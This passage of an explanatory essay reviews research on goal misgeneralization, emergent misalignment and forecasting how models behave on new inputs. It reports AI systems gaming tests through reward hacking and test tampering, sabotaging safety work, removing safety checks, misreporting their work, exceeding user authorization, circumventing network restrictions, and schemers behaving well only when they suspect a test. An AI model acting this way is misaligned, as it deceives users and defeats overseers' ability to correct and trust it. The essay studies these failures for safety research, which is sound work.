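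The parts of a single agent can learn different rules. The CoinRun agent has an actor, which chooses its moves, and a critic, which estimates the reward still to come. The critic's estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference to them. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases in which it got that far. It would have stopped at the wall if the actor had learned the same rule as the critic. The actor had apparently learned to move right and the critic to value the wall, although both had trained on the same levels.

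### Losing a skill and misusing it

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that failed in two ways. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. In training, another player visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it lost its skill and got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead replaced the other player with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still avoided obstacles as well as before, but it followed that player along the wrong route. It kept following even though it lost points at each wrong sphere and received its score as an input.

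The second failure was worse. An agent that does nothing or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1 in this game, while the one that followed the bad guide ended with a large negative score. A system that fails but keeps its skills can cause much worse outcomes than the accidents caused by a system that has lost them.

Shah, Varma and colleagues say that behaviour is consistent with a goal if it amounts to performing some task well, so an agent can have a "goal" in this sense without representing one. They count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the system could also have done the intended task in the new setting, perhaps after a little further training. The dispute over whether networks have goals therefore matters less here than for scheming.

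Langosco and colleagues propose a statistical test for distinguishing the two failures. It compares the probability of the agent's path if the agent is pursuing some goal with the probability if it is following a fixed policy with no goal. They tried the test on constructed paths through a small grid. For a path that led efficiently to the goal's former location, the probability of goal-directed behaviour was over 0.999. For a path that became incoherent when the starting point moved, it was about 0.07. The test is impractical for large systems because it needs a list of possible goals with a prior over them.

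Similar failures occur in language models without reinforcement learning. Shah, Varma and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of a dialogue in which the computer evaluates an expression such as *j* + *o* − 6. Every example had two unknowns, so the computer always asked the user for values before answering. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it first asked what 6 was. The ten examples fit both "ask for whatever is unknown" and "ask at least one question". Gopher followed the second rule, even though the prompt included an instruction to answer once all the values were known.

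In most of these experiments, the researchers deliberately built the coincidence into the training. The results show that a network can learn the unintended rule and keep its skills, but not how often this happens when nobody has arranged the coincidence. The agent that followed the bad guide is better evidence on that point, since other researchers had built it for a different purpose.

### Insecure code and general malice

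In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and argued for eradicating humanity. Experts surveyed before the result was published found it highly unexpected, according to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues).

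The 6,000 examples fit at least two policies. A model could learn the narrow policy of writing insecure code when a user asks for code and otherwise answering as before, or the broad policy of harming the user whatever the question. Most people would probably have expected it to learn the narrow one, since the examples are all about code.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested how general the effect is in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, along with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each question. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers, then asked each copy 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned,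 and no set of correct answers did. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Fine-tuning on correct answers, which served as a control, did not cause misalignment, so the effect did not come from fine-tuning on these topics alone. Fine-tuning on secure code was also harmless. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, perhaps in part because the obviously wrong ones more often led to absurd replies, which the researchers did not count as misaligned.

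Safety training does not seem to cause the misalignment either. Wang and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. The effect also occurs in smaller models. Wang and colleagues report that Turner and colleagues obtained misaligned answers 40% of the time from models with as few as 14 billion parameters, while 99% of the answers remained coherent.

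Wang and colleagues also produced the effect by reinforcement learning. They rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers, for wrong answers in four fields. The model became misaligned on other subjects as well, even though a reward is a single number and carries far less information than a complete example of a bad answer. The researchers infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents something like it.

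### Why training finds the broad solution

Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared broad misalignment with narrow misalignment, which is confined to the training task. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), Soligo's group argues that the broad kind is easier to induce.

This comes close to measuring an inductive bias. Most experiments produce only one of the rules that fit D equally well, so researchers can't compare them. Here, the narrow and the broad solution can both start from the same pretrained model and fit the same bad examples. If one is easier to reach, the difference can't come from the labels and must come from the learning procedure, including what the model learned in pretraining. How easily training reaches a solution also depends on choices such as the size of the training steps, so the result is not a prior probability. But it concerns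 the quantity that decides the outcome according to the second premise.

Another way to gauge the bias is to measure how much additional data is needed to overcome it. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports on six models fine-tuned on equal parts ordinary chat and bad medical, financial or sports advice. Only one of the six became significantly misaligned in general, at a rate of 18% (± 8 points). The narrow and broad policies differ on ordinary chat, since a model that harms everyone would fit it badly.

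Correct examples from the same field have a different effect, because they contradict both policies. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. Lower shares may still matter, because an internal feature associated with misalignment became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, even though the model scored 0% on the misalignment questions.

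The effect also seemed easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a model that insecure code had made misaligned and trained it on good examples. After 35 steps of four examples each, the rate of misaligned answers was 0.1% with secure code and 0.5% with good health advice. The model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code, so it had moved closer to the narrow policy of writing insecure code but otherwise behaving well. This suggests that the network can implement such a policy even though the original training did not lead to it.

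*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts doubt on how deep this recovery goes. Its experiments reproduced the misalignment and the almost immediate return to good behaviour, but the quick recovery seemed to depend largely on the length of the answers in the training data. After evening out the lengths without changing the answers' meaning, the experimenters found that models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. They consider the phenomenon more brittle than earlier work implied.

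### An evil character or a matter of distance

Wang and colleagues attribute the broad effect to characters in the pretraining text. To predict novels, arguments and satire, a model has to learn how different kinds of people speak, including malicious ones. Making a malicious character more prominent raises the probability of every bad answer in the fine-tuning data at once. On this account, the narrow policy takes longer to describe than the broad one, because it requires both the character and a condition limiting it to requests for code.

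Their evidence comes from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many features that people can try to interpret. They looked for features that had become more active after fine-tuning, then strengthened or weakened them. Ten strongly affected misalignment. The most important was most active on speech by morally dubious characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. The reasoning models trained to give wrong answers also sometimes mentioned playing another character, such as a "bad boy", before they answered.

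Li, Dai and colleagues dispute that fine-tuning simply switches the model to an evil character. They rewrote some of the training data in a different format while keeping its content, for example by turning bad medical advice into computer functions that return the same advice. Changing the format from advice to code reduced the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%. If the model were learning only to be malicious, the format should have mattered much less.

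The experiments also revealed no single internal direction that corresponds to misalignment in every model. The directions extracted from models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The average between the medical-advice and insecure-code directions was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned. Fine-tuning also had a weaker effect on questions that the original model represented as unlike the training data, whereas the effect of instructing a model to play an evil character did not follow this pattern.

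These results are strong evidence against a single switch shared by every dataset, but weaker evidence against characters in general, because Wang and colleagues also found several features, in different mixtures. In their tests, models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control or to violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. A model might learn different unpleasant characters from different data, and show each one more strongly when a question resembles the data it came from.

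Better measurement would help decide between the explanations. Many studies have used fewer than ten questions, and Domingues and colleagues note that the results change with the questions, the judge and the score that counts as misaligned. They assembled 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, and used them to test eight open models with thirteen training datasets. They left out items from the same field as the training data to avoid counting behaviour the models had been taught directly. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained each model on good answers to the same questions, and these controls showed almost no misalignment.

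Models that misbehaved at nearly the same overall rate could do so in quite different ways. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned each model only once per dataset, so they could not tell how much of that difference came from the random seed, which is known to affect emergent misalignment. They also point out that the competing explanations are based on different models, data and training methods, and that nobody has yet tested them against one another. Emergent misalignment is well established, since several groups have produced it and the controls do not have it, but its size in any particular model is much harder to predict.

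### From cheating on tests to sabotage

Commercial developers would not deliberately train an assistant on insecure code, but they do train models by reinforcement learning on programming tasks, where automatic tests determine the reward. A model can sometimes pass by altering the tests or writing the expected answers into its code instead of solving the problem. This is called reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how the reward is calculated.

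In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues studied the wider effects of reward hacking. They gave models factual knowledge about reward hacks in pretraining and then trained them in environments where such hacks were possible. According to *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), the models reliably learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training they began to misbehave in other ways, including attempts to sabotage safety work. One countermeasure, a form of inoculation prompting, reduced the spread. It tells the model to misbehave in the training prompt so that the model is less likely to do so when the instruction is absent.

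The sabotage began when the cheating did. If general damage from long training had caused it, there would be no particular reason for that timing. The two behaviours also have different explanations. Cheating earned more reward than honest failure, so it reflects a conflict between the score and good behaviour, like the ink marks on the skin photographs. But a model that cheated on programming tests and otherwise behaved well would have scored just as high, so the wider change, including the sabotage, must have come from the inductive bias.

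Wang and colleagues found a milder version of this. A weak grader failed to detect when a version of o3-mini tampered with the tests, and by the end of training the model was trying to cheat about 80% of the time. With a stricter grader, the same model rarely tried to cheat. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating. All the models, including those that cheated, scored 0% on the 44 misalignment questions.

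More specific tests did find differences. Both cheating models were more likely than their honest counterparts to answer confidently when a question required a tool they did not have. They were also more likely to remove safety checks that stood in the way of a target, such as making a program run faster. The GPT-4o version was more likely to invent facts about events after its training data ended, but the o3-mini version was not. The behaviour had therefore spread to other forms of dishonesty and corner-cutting, which developers would have missed if they had used only the general questions.

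### When good behaviour spreads

If training on bad advice about cars can make a model malicious, training it to behave well on one subject might improve its behaviour on others. Earlier work that Wang and colleagues cite showed signs of this. In work from 2022, models trained to follow instructions also did so in areas the training examples had not covered. In a 2024 study, fine-tuning a model on one set of facts could make it more truthful about unrelated facts.

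In a larger test, Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI described fifteen desirable traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, and had a language model write difficult conversations that called for these traits in twelve fields. They trained one model with ordinary reinforcement learning. A second model had the same amount of training, but 5% of its data consisted of the new conversations, and it was rewarded for behaving well in them. On 53 separately constructed tests of safety and benefit, the second model did better on 44, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

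The traits cover much of what such tests measure, so a narrower experiment is more relevant here. The researchers replaced 5% of the training data with conversations about health and tested the model on other subjects. It improved on 17 of 19 tests. The table shows four of the scores (higher is better).

| Test | Ordinary training | With 5% health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible programming tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
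| Not deceiving in its written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 |

The difference in the last row could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27), but the other three are statistically significant. If a model had learned only to be careful about medicine, we would not expect it to stop cheating on programming tasks.

The improvement seems to have come more from the rewards than from the conversations. When the researchers used the conversations from all twelve fields but rewarded general helpfulness, none of the ten tests they repeated improved significantly, whereas seven did with the original rewards. Similarly, in the controls for emergent misalignment, the same questions had opposite effects depending on the answers.

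Part of the gain came with more refusals, as the model trained on the traits refused 23.9% of the time on the safety tests, compared with 13.2% for the ordinary one. On questions neither model refused, it still did better on 19 of 20 tests. It also improved on 14 of 16 tests based on real users' conversations, so it is less likely to have only learned to recognize artificial tests. However, many of the tests are OpenAI's own, and the researchers were assessing their company's models, so replication elsewhere would be valuable.

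Training a model to have desirable traits may also limit how far the effects of later harmful training spread. The researchers fine-tuned two models to give bad medical advice, one with the desirable traits and one that had not yet had reinforcement learning. The first became nearly as bad as the second on one of the two health tests, but its score on the general misalignment test fell by only 0.08, compared with 0.36 for the second. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison does not show whether the traits or reinforcement learning in general made the difference.

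### Whether one mechanism explains both

Jagadeesh and colleagues start from the idea that a model's behaviour depends partly on broad traits, which training can strengthen in either direction. In one version of this idea, pretraining provides many characters, later training selects a helpful assistant from among them, and fine-tuning on good or bad examples changes what that assistant is like. As evidence, they cite Dupré la Tour's 2025 finding that training on bad advice suppresses internal features associated with a helpful assistant, and that reactivating these features restores good behaviour.

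Jagadeesh and colleagues found that a series of OpenAI models ranked quite differently from one safety test to another, with an average rank correlation of only 0.107 between tests. A single factor accounted for 28% of the variation, compared with 15% to 21% in shuffled data, so the tests do seem to have something in common, but that factor leaves most of the variation between models unexplained. The differing profiles of misaligned models also suggest that no single trait is responsible for all good behaviour.

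A weaker explanation fits all of the fine-tuning findings. Fine-tuning makes whatever change to the model most easily improves its score, and pretraining has already determined which kinds of behaviour change together. Writers who give reckless medical advice may often be reckless or malicious in other ways, and careful, honest writers tend to be careful and honest about more than one subject. A model that has learned these associations would generalize broadly from both bad and good examples. This explanation predicts little until someone finds out which behaviours are linked in a given model. It also does not cover CoinRun, where the agent had no pretraining on human text and "go right" was probably easier to learn.

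The good cases also fit the argument's second premise, because the labels did not determine the model's wider behaviour and something else did. They do count against assuming that this other factor usually works against what designers want. When the training examples show good conduct, a pretrained language model seems to extend it further than the examples require. But this tendency was found on tests that people can score, so it does not tell us how such a model would answer questions that nobody can score.

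### The case of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed to carry out complex tasks with little human involvement, which it had planned to launch in October. The model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond what users had authorized without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on telling users about its work.

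The model had also become better at finishing difficult tasks. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between making a model more persistent and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorized actions. OpenAI had also paused much of its work on its most capable models after a different model, an agent in training, got around network restrictions on 20 September.

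None of these reports attributes the problem to generalization. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* says that OpenAI still planned to investigate the cause. Training may have rewarded the model for finishing tasks when this seldom involved exceeding the user's limits. "Finish the task" and "finish the task within the limits" would then have earned almost the same reward, as reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand wall did in CoinRun. Alternatively, exceeding the limits may sometimes have earned more reward, in which case the fault lay in the reward. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how the model behaved in training and what the graders rewarded, and the reports describe neither.

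## Whether off-distribution behaviour can be predicted

Researchers discovered the failures in these games and fine-tuning experiments by testing for them. Developers would be much better off if they could predict how a model will behave on new inputs, and the four premises do not rule this out. Even if many rules fit the labels, training might select among them so regularly that measurements on familiar inputs indicate what the model will do on unfamiliar ones. There is good evidence of such regularities, both in image classification and in how bad behaviour spreads after fine-tuning.

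### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from simple methods such as nearest neighbours to large neural networks. They tested each model on data from the same source as its training data and on data from a different source, then plotted the two accuracies against each other. In most cases the points lay close to a line, so a model's accuracy on the first test predicted its accuracy on the second, which was usually lower. Bounds like the one by Ben-David and colleagues limit the gap between the two accuracies but do not imply any particular pattern within that limit.

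The line is straightest on a special scale. The probit transform, written Φ⁻¹, converts a rate p into the point on the standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 5% becomes −1.645 and 95% becomes 1.645. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where small changes in a rate mean more. The relation is then

Φ⁻¹(rate on the new source) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training source),

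where α is the intercept and β the slope. Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.8. A rate of 50% on the training source becomes 0, so the prediction is −0.5, which converts back to 31%. A rate of 5% gives −0.5 + 0.8 × (−1.645) = −1.816, or about 3.5%.

Among 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and tested on a newer collection of the same kind, a line relating accuracy on the original data to accuracy on the new data had an R² of 0.997, meaning that it accounted for 99.7% of the variation. Among 162 models that classified satellite images and were then tested on images from later years, R² was 0.984. Changing a network's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the same line.

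A high R² is compatible with the experiments of D'Amour and colleagues, in which copies of one network had the same test score but behaved differently on damaged photographs. R² is high partly because the models range from poor to excellent. If their transformed accuracies on the new source have a standard deviation of 0.5, an R² of 0.99 leaves a scatter of 0.05 around the line. For a model with an accuracy near 50%, that is about 2 percentage points, close to the 2.4 points by which the copies of ResNet-50 varied on pixelated images.

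### Why the line appears and when it fails

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model that produces such a line. The inputs of each class form a round cloud with spread σ, centred at μ for one class and at −μ for the other. A shift multiplies the centres by a, moves them a distance b in opposite directions along a random line Δ, and multiplies the spread by c. For a classifier that adds up the inputs with weights θ,

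Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (a/c) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b(θ·Δ) / (cσ‖θ‖).

The last term depends on the angle between the shift and the classifier's weights. In many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any fixed one, so this term nearly vanishes and leaves a straight line. For example, suppose a = 0.7, b = 0.5, c = 1 and σ = 1 in 100,000 dimensions. With 95% probability, the last term is between −0.005 and 0.005, and a classifier that was 95% accurate falls to about 87.5%. Someone who knew the classifier could choose a shift of the same size that makes the term −0.5 and lowers the accuracy to about 74%.

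The model therefore predicts a line only when the shift is unrelated to the particular classifier and preserves the general shape of the data. When Miller and colleagues added noise of equal strength in every direction to the CIFAR-10 photographs, R² was 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of variation as the photographs.

Models that classified images of breast tissue showed no precise linear relationship between accuracy at familiar hospitals and accuracy at a new one. Among models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95%. The variation remained after each model's results were averaged over ten training runs. A hospital could not have used accuracy at the familiar hospitals to tell which of these models would be useful.

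In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found that the relation can even reverse, so that models that perform better on the new source perform worse on the old one. In such cases, developers who keep the model with the best score on the old source will miss the best models for the new one.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identify one cause. If some training labels are wrong, a network can fit them only by using features that have nothing to do with the task. These features do little harm on the training source, but a shift can move many of them at once. In their linear model, suppose the classifier uses k irrelevant features with weights of size 1, the shift pushes each against the classifier by 0.2 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and no example is more than 5 units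 inside its class. Their theorem then puts the chance that the shift turns a right answer into a wrong one at

at least 1 − exp(−k(0.2 − 5/k)² / 2).

This is about 68% with 100 irrelevant features and over 99.9% with 400. In the simulations, more data raised accuracy on the training source but lowered it on the new source, because a larger dataset contained more wrong labels to memorize.

They found the same reversal with satellite images, after training more than 400 networks on data with a misleading link between region and label. The correlation was negative among networks that had fully memorized labels with noise added at a probability of 0.5. It was positive among those that trained without the noise or did not fully memorize the noisy labels. A noise probability of 0.5 is high, and in a similar experiment with coloured digits the correlation stayed positive when there was little noise.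 Developers can therefore avoid the reversal, but only if they know that their data has this problem.

### Forecasting unsafe and flattering answers

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, looked for similar lines in the spread of bad behaviour. They fine-tuned five open language models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on objectionable answers in a single field. Some training sets contained unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, and others contained sycophantic (excessively flattering) answers to legal or medical questions. A language model judged how often each fine-tuned model gave the same kind of answer in the field it had trained on (in-domain) and in other fields (out of domain), such as cooking or home repairs. The researchers varied the learning rate, the length of training and the amount of data to get many points for each pair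 of fields.

For all 14 pairs in the main comparison, a single line through the points from all five models had an R² of at least 0.9. Emergent misalignment therefore follows a measurable pattern, though it surprised experts when it first appeared in models trained on insecure code. The more often a model gives unsafe medical advice after such training, the more often it gives unsafe advice about home repairs, and the relation is similar across models from different developers.

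A developer with a new model needs to know whether the line fitted to older models applies to it. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this by leaving out each model in turn and predicting its behaviour from the other four. The median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice, so in half of the unsafe-advice tests the line left at least about a third of the variation unexplained.

OLMo-3-7B shows how a forecast can fail. When the researchers trained it on extreme sports and tested it on medicine, its slope was 0.16, while the other models had slopes of 0.39 to 0.66. Suppose the intercept is −0.5 and the in-domain rate rises from 50% to 90%. The out-of-domain rate then rises from 31% to 38% with a slope of 0.16, but to 56% with a slope of 0.5. OLMo-3-7B was less sensitive than the others, but the next unusual model could be more sensitive, and its developers would not know until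 they tested it in both fields.

Common ways of restraining fine-tuning hardly changed the slopes. For the 14-billion-parameter model, varying weight decay or using LoRA, which limits each layer's update to a small number of new parameters, changed them by at most 0.13. These methods reduced the spread of unsafe advice mainly by making the models learn less of it.

The choice of which layers to train had a larger effect. Updating only the last three layers produced lower slopes for unsafe advice than updating only the first three, in all ten pairs of fields and in 48 of 50 comparisons within a single model. For transfer from medicine to home repairs, the slope was 0.37 with the last layers and 0.63 with the first. Sycophancy, however, was about as common out of domain as in-domain, whichever layers the researchers trained. A developer therefore cannot assume that a method that limits the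 spread of one kind of bad behaviour will also limit another.

### Distance from the training data

Fitting such a line requires scored answers from the new field. Li, Dai and colleagues looked for a predictor that is available before fine-tuning and needs no scores. They ran the original model on the training prompts and averaged its internal activity to find the centre of the training data. They then measured how far each of 822 test questions lay from this centre. The questions came from real chatbot conversations, and the researchers kept only those that a malicious assistant could answer harmfully.

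After fine-tuning on insecure code or bad advice, the models gave more harmful answers to questions closer to the centre. The rank correlation between distance from the centre and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training set. It was only −0.07 for the original models, so the pattern was nearly absent before fine-tuning.

Li, Dai and colleagues calculated this correlation from the averages of groups of up to 20 questions, sorted by distance, which hides much of the variation between individual questions. They reported the result for the layer with the strongest correlation, although many other layers showed the same tendency. The language model's scores for the answers are fairly rough, with a rank correlation of 0.60 with human scores on a sample of 200.

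Distance also failed to predict the effect of small changes in wording. Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question could change the average harmfulness of the answers by more than 50 points on a 100-point scale. The rank correlation between distance and these changes was between −0.06 and −0.12. A direction in the network's activity that had been fitted to the harmfulness of earlier answers predicted the changes better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75. But fitting it required scored answers from the fine-tuned model, so this method could not make predictions before the model had been fine-tuned and some of its answers scored.

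The damage from bad training data weakens on questions unlike those in the data, which is reassuring. If good behaviour spreads in the same way, it would also weaken on the questions least like those in safety training. This remains a conjecture, because Li, Dai and colleagues studied only harmful fine-tuning.

### Whether a persona explains the pattern

These results bear on the dispute over whether narrow training has broad effects because it brings out a malicious persona learned in pretraining. If a single persona were responsible, developers could find its internal representation once and suppress it in every model built from the same pretrained model.

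Removing such directions could backfire badly in the experiment by Li, Dai and colleagues. The model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers to 4.48% of general questions. Removing its own misalignment direction reduced the rate to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in a model with the same origin that was trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%. Like the effect of data format, this suggests that the result of such training depends heavily on the particular data.

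They also argue against a general evil persona by comparing the fine-tuned models with models that they had only instructed to be evil. On average over four models, the correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.75 after fine-tuning and −0.08 with the instruction. But the results differed greatly between models. For OLMo-3.1, the correlation was −0.65 after fine-tuning and −0.66 with the instruction, so this measure did not distinguish the two in that model.

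Mukherjee and colleagues use "persona" for any consistent pattern of behaviour that can be described briefly, so their lines do not require a character inside the model. Of their two traits, sycophancy spread evenly to other fields, as a character trait might, while unsafe advice spread to some fields more than others. A persona that appears more strongly on familiar subjects could explain both results. That explanation helps with forecasting only if someone can tell beforehand which subjects are familiar to the model, and measuring distance is one attempt to do so.

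### What a guarantee would need

A forecast can be useful without being a guarantee. To guarantee good behaviour on D*, developers would need to know, before using the model, an upper limit on how often it will behave unacceptably there. The limit would have to hold for that model and that shift, and developers would have to find it without any correct answers from D*.

The lines do not provide this, because researchers fitted them with labels from the new source. Developers who have such labels can measure the model's error there directly, as the hospital could by paying radiologists to label more scans. The line saves them work on the next model. For a new source without labels, they would have to assume that its line resembles earlier ones, but there may be no line, as with the tissue images.

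One method, which Mukherjee and colleagues credit to 2022 work by Baek and colleagues, estimates accuracy without these labels from how often different models agree on the new inputs. But models can agree on a wrong answer, as the hundred fine-tuned copies of BERT almost always did on one type of passive sentence.

The trends also describe rates, and they are least certain where the rates are very low. The table shows what two lines that both have an intercept of −0.5 would predict.

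| In-domain rate | Out of domain, slope 0.8 | Out of domain, slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 6.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 0.93% |

The two lines agree at an in-domain rate of 50%, but at 0.1% their predictions differ by a factor of six, and both exceed the in-domain rate. Small samples do not help to choose between the lines, because Mukherjee and colleagues have to adjust rates of zero to place them on the probit scale. Their formula treats a model that gives no unsafe answers in 100 attempts as having a rate of about 0.5%. If a system were used ten million times, even the lower prediction in the last row would mean 15,000 failures, and the line could not be used to identify the inputs that caused them.

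Every point on these plots also depends on a judge who can recognize the behaviour. A judge can easily recognize unsafe advice about cooking, but not a false answer that every available expert would accept, so nobody could plot how often a model gives such answers. On questions that experts can check, the direct translator and a simulator of those experts would occupy the same point, so no line through such points could distinguish them.

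### One attempt and many ordinary shifts

Carlsmith calls the most demanding version of the problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Some inputs give a capable AI system a real opportunity to escape human control. Developers cannot train or test the system on these inputs without risking its escape, and if it takes control, they cannot correct the mistake. They therefore have to train and test it only on other inputs and rely on it to refuse the opportunity when it comes.

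He does not think this makes success impossible. People can be confident that a close friend would not kill them given the chance, even though the friend has never had one. To show when such confidence is reasonable, he describes an AI system that has never dealt with fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. The system can press a button that would give it more computing power, which would help with almost any task, but developers train it not to. Before it meets Dolphins fans, they can withhold fans of several other teams from training and check how it behaves when it first meets each group. If it never presses the button, there is little reason to expect it to do so with Dolphins fans.

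Like a forecast from a fitted line, this inference assumes that the new shift resembles others that developers have studied and that it is unconnected to the particular model. Carlsmith warns that the first assumption may fail in the step from safe to dangerous inputs, because an opportunity to take power could differ in important ways from anything that developers can safely arrange. A schemer would violate the second assumption by behaving well on exactly those inputs that it took for tests and changing its behaviour when it judged an opportunity to be real. The shift would then depend on the model's own judgement. In the model by Miller and colleagues, the linear relationship fails in a similar way when an adversary chooses the direction of the shift. Developers could try to stage a false opportunity, but Carlsmith doubts that they can count on deceiving a system more intelligent than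 themselves.

He thinks the remaining problem would be much easier, though possibly still very hard, if developers could rule out scheming and accurately judge the system's behaviour on safe inputs. They could then study how the system responds to many safe distribution shifts without it trying to mislead them.

Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, also objects to demanding too much. He responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current methods will give AI systems strange motives with catastrophic results. Part of their argument, as he reads it, is that too many functions fit the limited training data. He replies that this doesn't account for how well models often generalize, and that a system has to behave safely only on the inputs it will receive. Image classifiers can be reliable enough for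 practical use, even on somewhat unfamiliar photographs, although they make mistakes on specially altered pictures that would not fool a person.

Carlsmith's example is a system that values "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. This system is an unintended alternative in the sense of the first premise, but it is still safe if the two concepts agree wherever a lie would be dangerous. Carlsmith expects such differences to be tolerable when a system uses the concept to reject unacceptable actions, which resembles deciding whether a picture shows a cat. He expects much less tolerance when a system tries to maximize something, which is more like searching for the most catlike image possible and may lead to cases where the concepts differ.

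This is a fair correction to any argument based on the assumption that every difference between the learned rule and the intended one is a disaster. Developers still have to show that the differences lie outside the inputs they care about, and Carlsmith accepts that the standard of reliability must be "radically higher" for systems that might destroy the world than for image models. For an assistant that answers cooking questions, a forecast that is wrong by a factor of two may be good enough, because people can notice the bad answers and retrain the model. The same error could be unacceptable for a system that controls a laboratory.

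Developers can make off-distribution behaviour easier to predict by changing one thing at a time. Carlsmith recommends that they avoid making a system more capable while first exposing it to dangerous opportunities, because a gain in capability may alter its behaviour in deeper and less predictable ways. They would instead improve the system while it has only safe inputs, then test it thoroughly before giving it wider powers. OLMo3 changed suddenly between neighbouring checkpoints, which is a reason to test the exact version they intend to use.

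## Ways to choose the generalization instead of trusting it

Developers who cannot guarantee how a model will behave on D* can still try to control which rule training returns. They can target any of the four premises by collecting data that rule out more alternatives, having people extend the lessons of D to new inputs, changing the inductive bias, or finding a way to check the result. Each remedy relies on its own assumption, which is usually hardest to defend for the part of D* that nobody can label.

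### More varied data

The first premise is that several models fit D, so one response is to collect data with fewer coincidences. In *Just Ask for Generalization* (2021), the machine-learning researcher Eric Jang argues that large amounts of diverse data matter more for generalization than clever model biases. On this view, developers should use whichever training method absorbs varied data fastest. He thinks this is supervised learning, which fits a model to examples with known answers.

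A simple calculation supports him. Suppose a thousand features of a photograph, such as snow, a collar or evening light, could each serve as a shortcut for recognizing huskies. In a new collection, every feature appears in a random half of the photographs, whatever the breed. Each photograph then contradicts any given shortcut with probability ½. After 20 photographs, the expected number of shortcuts that still fit is 1,000 × 2⁻²⁰, or about 0.001. Nobody had to list the features in advance, whereas someone who adds huskies on grass has to think of grass first. (A network that strongly prefers whiteness would need many more than 20 photographs, since each one changes the odds by only a few bits.)

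Jang extends the principle to tasks for which nobody can supply the best answer. One of his examples, the Decision Transformer, learns from records of both good and bad behaviour, each marked with the reward that followed. Developers then ask it for behaviour that would earn a high reward. Another method, D-REX, adds varying amounts of noise to a mediocre policy's actions and trains a model to rank the results, on the assumption that more noise makes them worse. The ranking model can then recognize behaviour that is better than any it saw in training.

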